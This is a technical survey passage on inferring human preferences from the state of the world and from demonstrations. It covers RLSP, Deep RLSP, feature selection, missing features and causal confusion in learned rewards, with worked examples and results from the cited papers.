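Shah and colleagues built these worlds to show how the method behaves, and wrote the features by hand. Each world's feature list already included what mattered there, such as broken vases, broken trains and apples in baskets. The robot had to infer the sign and size of each feature's weight, but not which features to measure. The tests are therefore good evidence of what an environment model adds when the features are right, but they provide almost no evidence about robots that have to find their own features.

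### When the past is uncertain

A real robot won't know what the room looked like before Alice started. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with every starting state equally probable, and the method still worked. It inferred weaker weights, because in some possible pasts Alice had no chance to break the vase, and in others the basket already held an apple or two.

In two cases, RLSP did better when it didn't know the starting state. With a known start, it had fitted the weights too closely to a handful of histories. The weight on carpets, which Alice had mistakenly seemed to like, fell to near zero because many of the additional histories didn't cross a carpet. The robot also stopped breaking the far-away vase. Alice might now have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there to the black door went through the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she had avoided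 it.

The number of steps matters more. In the worked example, a robot that thought Alice had crossed the room twenty times rather than ten would get odds of about 500 to 1 from the same vase, up from 22 to 1. If the robot assumes too few steps, it learns little, because one or two actions could serve many different goals.

When the robot assumed that Alice had acted for more steps than she really had, the effect depended on the preference. It still learned what not to do, because a vase that stays intact for longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoided breaking it. But it became worse at harvesting apples, because collecting only two in 100 steps implied that Alice didn't want them much. In the battery world, the only history that fitted 100 steps had Alice waiting until the 98th to put the battery in, and hardly any reward function explains that.

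Shah and colleagues call the decline graceful because at worst the robot did about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call RLSP highly sensitive to the assumed number of steps. These judgements are compatible because the specified reward limits how badly the robot can do if it describes a useful task. In the apple world that reward was zero, so a robot that misread the past had no other guidance.

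### Simulating the past with neural networks

RLSP keeps an entry for every state, so it can't handle a body whose joints can take any angle. Lindner and colleagues developed Deep RLSP, a version that samples likely pasts instead of considering every possible one.

It builds each past one step at a time, starting from the observed state. One neural network, the inverse policy, guesses which action led to the current state. Another, the inverse dynamics model, guesses the state in which somebody took that action. By alternating between them, the program can work backwards as far as it likes. It then runs its current policy forwards from the beginning of that simulated past and adjusts the weights:

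change in θ ∝ (feature totals in the simulated past) − (feature totals under the current policy)

As in ordinary IRL, the program adjusts the weights until the two totals match, retraining the policy on the new reward after each adjustment.

The inverse policy has to change whenever the reward estimate changes, because the actions Alice took to reach a state depend on what she wanted. Lindner and colleagues therefore kept retraining it on the behaviour of the current policy. The reward estimate in turn depends on what the inverse policy infers about Alice's past actions, so errors in either can lead to errors in the other.

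The features come from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each state into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the state from them. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The network's training is self-supervised, so it needs no labels from people. The training data came from the simulated body acting mostly at random.

Deep RLSP still relied heavily on the physics simulator, which it used for forward simulations, so it only had to learn the backward model from data. Lindner and colleagues also tried learning the forward dynamics and simulating longer pasts, without success.

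### When simulating the past helped

For the main tests, Lindner and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated bodies to run, hop or balance. They then tested whether Deep RLSP could recover the behaviour from a single state taken from one of these runs. A simulator state includes velocities as well as positions, which makes the task easier than working from a photograph.

They also tested a simpler version that ignores the dynamics when choosing the weights. It takes the weights directly from the features of the observed state, without simulating the past, so the body earns reward for having the features it had in that state.

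| Task, learned from one state | Deep RLSP | Version that ignores dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running backwards | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 303 | 6 |

For the cheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, simulating the past cut the score by more than half. The observed state already showed the body moving backwards fast, and the task rewards speed. Simulating the past could therefore add little information, and the learned inverse models could introduce errors.

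The pole task gives one point for each step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000, so the simpler version's score means it dropped the pole almost at once. This is probably because the reward is a weighted sum, which gives more reward for more of a feature. A runner needs more speed, but a balanced pole is upright and nearly still, and going further in any direction means falling over. The simulated past adds the information that the pole has been upright for a while, although poles fall unless someone keeps correcting them. Like the vase in a busy room, the pole stays as it is only because of what someone does.

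The training data for the pole included runs by an expert, so the score of 303 did not come from one observed state and random motion alone. It is also less than a third of the maximum. Still, the two tasks suggest when dynamics matter. A robot can do well by reproducing the observed state if that state displays what the person wants, but if the state matters because of the work that went into it, the robot has to know what would have happened without that work.

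The gridworld results support this reading. Lindner and colleagues report failures in the gridworlds for the version that ignores dynamics. The toy train example shows why we should expect such failures, since a reward for matching the observed features favours states where the train is wherever it was when the robot looked.

Lindner and colleagues also used Deep RLSP to copy skills for which nobody had written a reward function, including a cheetah balancing on its front leg. They judged the results from videos. The copy had learned the general idea, but it didn't balance especially well and its head sometimes touched the ground. For comparison, they note that teaching the cheetah to run forward from human feedback took 750 comparisons between video clips.

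The learned features were good enough for moving a body around because speeds and joint angles make up most of the simulator's state, so a network that has to reconstruct that state almost has to record them. Lindner and colleagues did not expect self-supervised learning to find the door features in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds. The doors never move, so a network can reconstruct the room perfectly without learning that standing at the purple door is different from standing anywhere else. That difference matters only to someone who wants to go through the door. The simulated bodies are therefore a much easier test of learned features than the vase room would be.

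### Bias towards the status quo

RLSP assumes that Alice has already arranged the world as well as she could in the time she had. The reward it infers therefore strongly favours the observed state, including the parts that Alice would like to change. Shah's 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias". For example, if Alice's room is messy, the robot will not infer from the state of the room that it should tidy up.

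This bias is partly an advantage. Many changes to a room that suits its owner would make it worse, so doing nothing is often sensible. But when Alice asks the robot for help, she wants something to change, so her instructions conflict with the inferred reward.

Adding the two rewards doesn't settle the conflict. Suppose the robot infers a weight of −2 for a broken vase and, because Alice has left the shelves untidy, −1 for each tidied shelf. Her instructions add λ for each tidied shelf, so the robot starts tidying only if λ is more than 1. If pushing the vase over would let it reach three more shelves, it gains 3(λ − 1) and loses 2, so it breaks the vase once λ exceeds about 1.67. The robot does what Alice wants, tidying without breaking the vase, only if λ is between 1 and about 1.67, and she has no way of knowing that.

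Shah and colleagues also tried centring the prior for Alice's weights on the specified reward. This looks more principled than simple addition, but it assumes that her preferences are probably close to her instructions. The two will differ in a predictable way, since the instructions are about what she wants changed. In tests, both approaches performed about equally well, with simple addition slightly ahead.

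Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest separating what Alice was trying to do, such as reach the black door, from what she was careful to preserve, such as the vase. The robot would preserve the same things while pursuing its own task instead of hers. It can't easily tell the two apart from one state produced by one person. A robot that could compare several people, or one person on several errands, might find that the vases stay intact whatever the errand.

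The dissertation proposes using the inferred reward as a starting belief that later evidence can overrule. The robot tries to maximise a reward that only Alice knows. It first looks at the room, then learns more from her. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* provides a common form for combining this evidence by treating the observed state as if Alice had chosen it, so the robot can analyse it in the same way as her praise or punishment. An untidy shelf is then weak evidence that she likes it that way, and one request to tidy it can outweigh that evidence.

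### Preferences that leave no trace

RLSP can detect only those preferences that Alice acts on. For example, people want oxygen in the air, but Shah and colleagues point out that it is there in spite of what people do, so the method would not infer this preference. A robot that examined the air might even conclude that people want more carbon dioxide, because they put so much effort into activities that produce it. Household robots have little influence on the atmosphere, but a more capable system might have more.

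Another problem is that the robot treats its arrival as the end of Alice's plan. Suppose it arrives the day before she moves house, when she has spent a week filling her living room with boxes. Because this took a lot of effort, the robot infers that she likes having boxes there. It can make this mistake even with a perfect environment model and features that include boxes, because it assumes she had no plans for the next day. If it modelled Alice as planning further ahead, it could treat the boxes as a step towards something else, but one state may not show what that is.

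Most rooms also reflect more than one person's behaviour. If Alice's flatmate lines up the shoes every evening and Alice kicks them about every morning, the room at noon depends on both. RLSP assumes a single agent, so it would infer a moderate preference for neatness that neither flatmate has. Lindner and colleagues leave the problem of several people open. In their experiments, the "human" and the "robot" also had the same body, so the robot could simply use the policy it had inferred, whereas Alice's robot would have to translate her preferences into actions for a different body.

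Errors in the assumptions also matter more when the robot sees only one state than when it has a fuller record. The visitor who misunderstood dust could have corrected the mistake by watching Alice for a day, but a robot that sees one state has nothing to check its model against. Shah and Krasheninnikov add that nobody can learn how the world works from one state, so a robot would have to learn the dynamics by acting and improve its account of the past as it went.

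### Later work

The closest successor, from cognitive science, is a model by Chandra and colleagues of how people look at a picture of a scene and guess what someone in it is trying to do. It drops the fixed number of steps and assumes that the picture could come from any moment on the way to a goal. The probability of the picture is then a sum over all paths that pass through the observed state, with each path's probability divided by its length. If a 5-step path and a 20-step path are equally probable, the shorter one contributes four times as much, because a random moment on it is four times as likely to be the one in the picture.

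Lopez-Brau and others had earlier simulated people's paths from the entrance of a room and discarded every path that missed the observed state. On a grid of 49 squares, this took more than 300,000 paths for each possible goal. Chandra and colleagues instead start at the observed state and simulate forwards to the goal and backwards to possible origins, so every path includes that state. With ten samples per goal, they got results of similar quality. They borrowed the idea from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera.

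They compared the model with the judgements of 200 people. In one task, a fire alarm had interrupted someone spelling a word with six letter blocks, and participants guessed which blocks the person had touched. The model's answers correlated strongly with the participants'. Ten samples were not always enough. For the blocks, estimates from ten samples differed from those from 1,000 samples by an average of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference was 0.05 for a simple grid where the person could have started anywhere.

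Agreement with human guesses is a sensible test for a theory of human intuition, but a weaker one for a robot that has to be right about Alice's preferences. The method removes much of the computation needed to simulate the past, but the two main requirements remain. It computes a probability for every goal on a list supplied in advance, and the experiments also supply the rules of each world.

Robotics researchers have mostly had robots infer where things belong without working out how they got there. *ConSOR* (2023) describes a robot that looks at partly filled containers and puts new items where they fit, such as a box of oatmeal near the cereal. The robot relies on what kinds of objects they are, and doesn't need to be given a goal or to simulate the past. *Inferring Past Human Actions in Homes with Abductive Reasoning* (2022), by contrast, tests how well vision models can work out from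 one image what a person has done and in what order, but it doesn't cover what the person wanted.

Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, tested this approach on data from 72 people, who arranged household objects in simulated pantries, fridges, dressers and other furniture. They built 110,000 test cases from these arrangements. Methods that used both a person's earlier arrangements and the current state of the shelves did better than methods that used only one. Their own method, which uses a large language model to summarise each person's habits, came closest to reproducing the arrangements people had made.

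Real users varied more from one arrangement to the next, and differed more from each other, than the invented users in earlier datasets, who follow fixed rules such as putting all produce on the middle shelf. Someone might care that the mugs are together but not which shelf they are on. A robot that saw only one arrangement could easily conclude that the person prefers that shelf, which is another reason to observe more than one state.

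In this dataset, somebody placed every object on purpose, so there is no need to work out, as RLSP tries to, which parts of a scene reflect a choice and which just happened. In a lived-in kitchen, a robot of this kind might mistake three empty bottles left beside the sink for a preference and add a fourth.

Such systems depend even more on their features because they have no model of the past. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) makes its choice of features explicit. It describes arrangements by four measures, called spatial, habitual, semantic and commonsense, and turns each into a cost that a planner can minimise. People can understand and dispute these measures, unlike the numbers inside an autoencoder, but the researchers had to choose them before the robot observed any shelves.

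As of late 2026, no published system appears to have used RLSP to learn a real household's preferences. Lindner and colleagues thought their simple methods for learning features and inverse models were unlikely to work in much larger environments, and hoped that better models of the world would help. A robot could learn from such models that vases don't mend themselves and that bottles pile up beside sinks, but it would still need a description of the kitchen that includes what matters to Alice.

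## What the choice of features adds, and how it fails

Suppose a larger version of Alice's home has 100 states, with five actions available in each. A reward function with a separate value for each action in each state has 500 unknowns, but her policy has only 400 independent numbers. If rewards depend on the state alone, there are 100 unknowns. Suppose the observer then describes each state by four features: the number of broken vases, whether Alice is late, the number of dusty surfaces and the number of muddy footprints. If the reward is linear in these features, r(s) = θ · f(s), only the four weights are unknown.

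Four weights can't reproduce most of the policies that 400 numbers can describe. If no weights come close to reproducing Alice's behaviour, the observer can conclude that the features are wrong or that she doesn't choose the way the model assumes. A reward function with 500 free numbers can fit any noisy policy, so the observer could never detect either problem from a poor fit.

Features also let the observer judge states that nobody has seen. Suppose Alice visits only 30 of the 100 states, and the inferred weights are −4 for each broken vase, −1 for lateness, −1 for each dusty surface and −2 for each footprint. The observer can then calculate the reward of a state with two broken vases and one dusty surface as 2 × (−4) − 1 = −9, even if Alice has never broken two vases. The calculation assumes that the second broken vase is as bad as the first. If she only needs one intact vase for her flowers,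 losing the last one may be much worse than losing a spare, and this feature list can't represent the difference.

### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used linear rewards to show that a robot can do as well as a person without finding out the person's weights. They define the feature expectations of a policy π as its average discounted total of each feature:

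μ(π) = E[f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + …]

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be taken outside the sum:

E[θ · f(s₀) + γθ · f(s₁) + γ²θ · f(s₂) + …] = θ · μ(π)

The left side is the expected total reward, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected total reward, whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations differ, their expected total rewards differ by at most the length of θ multiplied by the distance between the two vectors of feature expectations.

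In front of the original vase, Alice is late on 73% of trips and breaks an average of 0.134 vases per trip. A robot that matches both figures breaks vases as often as she does and earns the same reward, 0.73 × (−1) + 0.134 × (−4) ≈ −1.27 per trip. A robot given her weights would walk round the vase every time and earn −1.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It looks for the weights under which the person outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats the search. When no weights give the person more than a small advantage, some mixture of the collected policies nearly matches the person's feature expectations. The robot can choose one policy from the mixture at random each time it starts the task.

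The number of demonstrations that guarantees success depends on the number of features, k, and not on the number of states:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is the acceptable loss of reward and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, four features require about 4,060 demonstrations. Using a separate feature for each of the 100 states would require about 166,000.

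These are worst-case figures, and the experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In a grid of 16,384 squares divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more or never came that close. The algorithm needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had any reward.

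They also tried it on a simulated motorway, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. In one style, the driver went off the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane. In another, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The collision feature averaged 0.06 in both demonstrations. Yet the algorithm gave collisions a weight of 0.108 for the first style and only 0.009 for the second, where it gave the middle lane a weight of 0.813. The algorithm could tell the two styles apart because it compared each with other ways of driving, and the collisions in the second style were a by-product of staying in the middle lane.

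The weights looked sensible in these tests, but Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the true ones. The guarantee holds for every θ at once, so a robot can match Alice's totals without learning which θ is hers, though this doesn't matter if the robot only needs to imitate her.

The Boltzmann-rational model goes further by using the feature totals to choose particular weights. These weights are unique unless some combination of features has the same expected total whatever Alice does. In front of the vase, lateness plus twice the number of broken vases is such a combination, so her choices there couldn't distinguish weights of −4 for broken vases and −1 for lateness from weights of −2 and 0.

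### Features as a prior

A good list of features excludes most degenerate rewards because they aren't weighted sums of those features. The log-policy reward needs its own number for every action in every state. The single-state reward needs a feature that picks out the observed state, but any weights on Alice's four features favour all rooms with the same number of broken vases, dusty surfaces and footprints equally, wherever the cushions are. Potential shaping can use a different number for each of the 100 states, but very few of the resulting rewards are weighted sums of the four features. The zero reward remains, since every weight can be 0, and the model of noisy choice deals with it.

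In Bayesian terms, choosing the features means giving a prior probability of zero to every reward function they can't express. If an observer doubts that Alice cares about vases, seeing her take a few detours can change their mind. But an observer with no feature for vases gives that possibility a probability of zero, and no number of detours can raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero.

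A short list of features doesn't guarantee a useful reward. The log-policy reward needs only one feature, ln π(a | s), with a weight of 1. At the other extreme, Abbeel and Ng note that a separate feature for each state-action pair makes every reward function expressible, including all the degenerate ones. The four features help because somebody chose them with an idea of what people care about in a house, rather than to fit Alice's behaviour.

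*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) adds that the restriction applies no matter how the observer combines the features. A neural network could learn that the last intact vase matters more than the others if its inputs included the number of intact vases. But it can't learn that Alice likes the curtains closed if its only inputs are her four features.

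### A neural network on thin data

Designers can avoid leaving out a feature by giving a neural network the whole state and having it learn its own features. A small network with 100 inputs, one for each of the house's 100 states, and two layers of 128 and 64 units has 21,249 adjustable parameters. It can give each state almost any reward. If Alice visits only 30 states, many settings of the parameters fit her behaviour equally well but give different rewards to the other 70. The rewards the network learns for those 70 then depend largely on its random starting values and the details of its training.

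Bobu and colleagues give the example of a person guiding a robot arm, which is holding a cup of coffee, around a laptop. This demonstration could mean that the person wants to keep the cup away from the laptop, keep it upright, or move it along a curved path. If the robot already has a feature for distance from the laptop, and few others, one demonstration may be enough. A network that works from the positions of every joint and object needs many varied demonstrations to rule out the alternatives.

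Large networks can succeed when data are plentiful, as in the Google Maps study, but a household robot might have only a dozen demonstrations from one person.

### When a feature is missing

Suppose Alice's detour round the vase takes her across a carpet, and the robot has features for lateness and carpets but not for broken vases. It knows that lateness has a weight of −1. To explain why she walks round on 73% of trips, it needs the detour to be worth 1 more than the direct route:

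−1 + c = 1

The robot therefore gives carpets a weight of c = 2, which fits her behaviour in the original room perfectly. If somebody takes the vase away, the robot predicts that she will still cross the carpet 73% of the time, but she does so only 27% of the time. A robot that acts on this reward function will also go out of its way to walk on carpets in other rooms.

Abbeel and Ng prove that small omissions from the features do limited damage. If the true reward in each state is within some amount of a weighted sum of the features, the robot's loss is at most proportional to that amount. This guarantees little if the missing feature is the number of broken vases, because each broken vase changes the reward by 4.

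Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, derive a bound that depends on which features are missing. They call their measure the teaching risk. When the learner sees some of the true features and not others, the teaching risk is

ρ = (length of the list of weights on the missing features) / (length of the list of all weights)

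where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. Alice's weights of −4, −1, −1 and −2 have a length of √22 ≈ 4.69. A robot without the feature for dust has a teaching risk of 1/4.69 ≈ 0.21, and one without the feature for broken vases has a risk of 4/4.69 ≈ 0.85. Haug and colleagues prove that if the learner perfectly matches the teacher's totals for the features it can see, and the weights are scaled to a length of 1, then

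difference in true reward ≤ ρ × (distance between the two policies' full feature totals)

If the learner matches only approximately, there is an extra term for the mismatch.

Their example shows how badly a learner can do even when it matches the teacher perfectly on the features it can see. Five squares in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, and the learner can see only whether it is in the middle square. The teacher moves right as quickly as possible, then back and forth between the two best squares. A learner that starts in each square equally often could match the teacher's visits to the middle square by moving left just as quickly, then back and forth between the two worst squares. Its average reward would approach −¾ per step, while the teacher's would approach +¾. The only feature the learner can see has a weight of 0 in the reward, so the teaching risk is 1, the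 highest possible value.

In this case, a worse demonstration is safer, because if the teacher moves between the middle square and the one to its right, the mirror image earns an average of −¼ instead of −¾. A better remedy is to teach the learner more features. Haug and colleagues propose repeatedly adding whichever available feature most reduces the teaching risk. In grids of 400 squares with 100 true features, where the teacher could choose from 70 randomly generated ones, this method did much better than adding features at random. It did almost as well as simulating the learner with every possible addition, which took far longer.

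The experiments also showed that the bound is pessimistic, because learners often performed well despite a fairly high teaching risk. This was especially common when the future counted for nearly as much as the present, because a learner then needs to know about only one good place, even if it is far away. The risk is hard to use in practice because the teacher has to know the true weights to calculate it. An engineer choosing sensors for a car may have a good idea of them, but a robot trying to find out what Alice wants does not.

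### Detecting that a feature is missing

A robot can sometimes tell that its list of features is incomplete without knowing what is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that does this by estimating how noisy the person's behaviour seems. The noise is measured by β, the inverse of the noise scale σ, so β = 0 means that the person acts at random. Most methods fix β in advance, but this robot estimates it together with the weights. If the person's behaviour looks random even under the best weights, the person probably cares about something that isn't on the list.

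For example, suppose the robot's only feature is lateness and it knows that Alice dislikes being late. It can't explain why she usually takes the slow route, so the best it can do is set β to 0 and treat her choices as coin tosses. If it adds a feature for broken vases, β rises to 1 and the model fits exactly. If the robot didn't know that Alice dislikes being late, it could explain the detours perfectly without the vase feature by giving lateness a weight of +1.

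To test the method, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features, including the distances to the table and the laptop. When the instruction was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When the instruction was to keep the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low for all weights.

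The method could still infer the wrong preference. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. Given one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence was much lower after all 12 demonstrations, because other people had avoided their bodies while passing close to the laptop. As with Alice's carpet, the mistake became clear only in a situation where the two explanations predicted different behaviour.

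The same idea works when a person pushes the robot to correct it. The robot compares the actual push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed its features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table. A push of 3 units down and 1 unit sideways has a squared size of 10, and 3 units straight down would have had the same effect on height with a squared size of 9. The difference is 1. If the sideways part is 4 units, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16, so the estimate of β is 16 times lower. The person was probably trying to change something other than the height. The robot then makes a smaller change to its weights, or none.

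In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that either did or didn't have the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, for example when people tried to turn the cup upright, a robot with a fixed β took the pushes as information about the cup's height and began to move erratically. A robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001). When the relevant feature was available, the two robots did equally well. People also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, though they didn't rate it higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

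The robot in this study avoided learning the wrong thing, but it didn't learn to keep the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β could also mean that the person doesn't choose in the way the model assumes. They also warn that the method works less well with richer sets of reward functions, because one of them can usually fit any small amount of behaviour. With a large neural network, the estimated β would therefore rarely be low.

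### When there are too many features

Giving the robot every available measurement avoids missing features but makes it easier to attribute Alice's behaviour to the wrong ones. If her detours always cross the carpet, a robot with features for both vases and carpets can explain her behaviour by either feature, or by any mixture of the two. With hundreds of measurements, some will match her preferences by chance.

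*Causal confusion* is a learner's reliance on something that merely accompanies the real cause. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, which are records of complete attempts at a task. The three simulated tasks were moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues trained an expert on each task's true reward function, added varying amounts of random action to produce better and worse attempts, and labelled the better attempt in each pair. They then trained a neural network on 52,326 pairs and used the learned reward to train a new policy.

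| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted preferences between new pairs almost perfectly but produced bad policies. Weak policy training can't explain this, because the bad policies scored higher than the good ones under the learned rewards. In the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 and the successful one scored 3.4.

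In nearly all the examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the distance from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. The true reward falls as the spoon gets further away in either direction, like −|d|, but the network learned something closer to −d. The two agree whenever the spoon is in front. When the spoon is 30 centimetres behind the head, −|d| is −30 but −d is +30, so the robot pushed the spoon past the person's face.

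In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement happened to be slightly more common in the better examples, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected the ranking of the training examples, where speeds were moderate. But a policy trained on the reward can increase the speed far beyond anything in the examples, until the reward for speed outweighs everything else. Accuracy on new pairs doesn't reveal the problem because they contain the same kinds of movement as the training pairs.

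Tien and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. Removing joint angles, speeds and other measurements that didn't affect the true reward greatly improved the reaching policy, and each additional irrelevant measurement made it worse. Removing irrelevant measurements didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the position of the spoon, which does affect the true reward. Errors and randomness in the preferences made the policies much worse, although the models' accuracy on new pairs stayed high. One set of models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

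Hiding a relevant feature made the network rely more on irrelevant ones. When the food on the spoon was hidden from the network, the success rate in the feeding task fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The network weighted a joint angle and parts of the robot's movements that had nothing to do with the true reward, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth while spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the hidden measurement was needed only to learn what the person wanted.

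Increasing the data to tens of thousands of comparisons, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant measurements all failed to help with the scratching task. A scratch counts only if the robot touches the right place, moves far enough from the last point of contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to determine this, but didn't learn to combine them. When Tien and colleagues added a single feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully, performance improved greatly.

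These experiments generated preferences from a formula, so they don't show how often real people's comparisons lead to such failures. They also used tasks in which the problem was known to occur. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to a well-known failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so agents learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. In that game the policy learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct, whereas with learned rewards the mistake can already be in the reward.

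### Language-model embeddings as features

Recent work on language models again uses a linear reward, but takes the features from a different source. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to recover the reward behind a model's training by comparing its answers with those of the original model. They represent each answer o by an embedding h(o), a long list of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the text, and assume that R(o) = θ · h(o). No person chooses these features, and the individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

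Each comparison rules out the weights that favour the wrong answer. Suppose two of the features are politeness and length. If the preferred answer in one pair is both politer and longer, a preference for either feature would explain the choice. A second pair whose preferred answer is politer but shorter rules out a reward based on length alone. Patel and colleagues therefore focus on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, which they call failures. They require the preferred answer to outscore the other by a larger margin in these pairs.

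The extra requirements provably leave fewer weights that fit, but this often means little, because an observer can often meet a larger margin by multiplying all the weights by ten, which doesn't change any preference. The requirement rules out more if large weights are penalized, as some are in this method. A smaller set of candidates also isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

The experiments provide better evidence. Patel and colleagues report that, for models trained to avoid toxic language, their method recovered the reward more accurately than standard IRL. Retraining a model with the recovered reward reduced toxicity nearly as much as using the original reward. However, classifiers can already measure toxicity from text, so it is a favourable case for finding the right features in an embedding. The results don't show that the same method would separate politeness from length when nearly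 all the examples are both polite and long.

### Teaching features to a robot

A robot can ask people to teach it features directly, rather than relying on the right ones to emerge from demonstrations. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced the feature trace, a sequence of states in which the value of one feature steadily decreases. To teach a robot arm about distance from a laptop, a person places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, without having to give any numbers. A trace of 20 states contains 190 pairs, and in each pair the earlier state should have the higher value. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, with some allowance for mistakes.

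In the later paper by Bobu and colleagues, if a person corrects the robot and its estimate of β falls below a threshold, the robot infers that it lacks a feature and asks for traces. It learns the feature, adds it to the list with a weight of 0 and then uses the correction to adjust that weight. The robot can therefore learn what the person was trying to correct, which it could not do with the earlier method.

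An expert taught a real robot arm six features, including height above the table, whether a cup was upright and distance from a person. Bobu and colleagues measured the errors in the learned features at 10,000 positions, many far from the traces. Four traces were enough to learn height above the table and distance from a laptop well. More complicated features, such as avoiding the space between two objects, needed more traces.

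They then asked 12 people who hadn't used the method before to teach three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. The resulting features had much smaller errors than an untrained network (p < 0.0001), and their errors were not significantly different from an expert's (p = 0.096). With so few people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they taught as well as the expert. All of them had a technical background, and several found it frustrating to move the arm with a mouse.

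Rewards built on the taught features usually generalised better than those of a neural network trained directly on demonstrations, though the advantage was less clear when beginners had taught all the features from scratch in the simulator. Irrelevant measurements can also make even a single feature hard to learn. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the traces, so they had to give the network only one or the other.

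Feature traces require the person to know which feature is missing. A language model could help by suggesting candidates. Given a description of Alice's room, it might list fragile objects, wet floors and sleeping cats, and it might remove joint angles from a list of measurements that could matter to her. Tien and colleagues recommend asking people which features are irrelevant, and a language model could answer many of the same questions with little effort. But its suggestions would mostly cover things that many people care about, and might not include the chipped mug that Alice keeps because it belonged to her grandmother. The robot also needs a way to measure each feature, and it can't tell from the word "fragile" which objects would break. Alice could teach it this with a few traces.

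People may also care about features that they can't name or demonstrate one at a time. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) give people the simpler task of picking the two most similar paths out of three. Suppose one path passes well to the left of Alice's vase, a second passes well to the right, and a third stays close to the first but brushes against the vase. Comparing positions would pair the first with the third, but Alice pairs the first with the second. The robot learns from her answer that distance from the vase matters and which side the path takes doesn't.

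The robot learns a short list of numbers for each path and adjusts it to reduce the following loss, where A and P are the two similar paths and N is the odd one out:

loss = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

Here d is the squared distance between two paths' lists, and α is a margin. If the robot begins with d(A, P) = 4, d(A, N) = 1 and α = 1, the loss is 4. Training moves A closer to P and farther from N, and the loss reaches 0 once d(A, P) is smaller than d(A, N) by at least α. The full method adds the same loss with A and P swapped. The robot can then use the list as features when it learns what different people want, so one set of similarity judgements can serve many people and tasks.

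In one simulation, each path consisted of 2,037 measurements, and the simulated person cared about four features. Bobu and colleagues found that training on similarity judgements produced features closer to those four, and rewards that generalised better, than training on preferences alone or without human input. Judgements from real people also helped significantly, but much less than in simulation, partly because people found it hard to examine the robot's paths on a screen.

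Some participants also struggled to weigh one feature against another. If a path resembles a second path in its distance from the laptop and a third in its distance from the table, which one a person judges more similar depends on which distance seems more important to them. People's judgements of similarity may therefore include some of the preferences the robot was going to learn afterwards.

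## The case that features are facts about the world

The most dependable features so far have come from people, who wrote lists, moved robot arms or compared paths. A robot would need much less of this help if a good enough model of the world already contained the right features. Considering this possibility in 2019, Rohin Shah expected a powerful AI system to share some of our ways of understanding the world, and the features they imply, because they seemed so natural. But he also suspected that they might seem natural only because people use them. He hoped to test this by having robots learn features without human labels. That approach later worked for moving simulated bodies, but it seemed unlikely to pick out a door.

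The optimistic argument has three steps:

1. Systems that predict the world well end up with similar features.
2. People's preferences are about those features.
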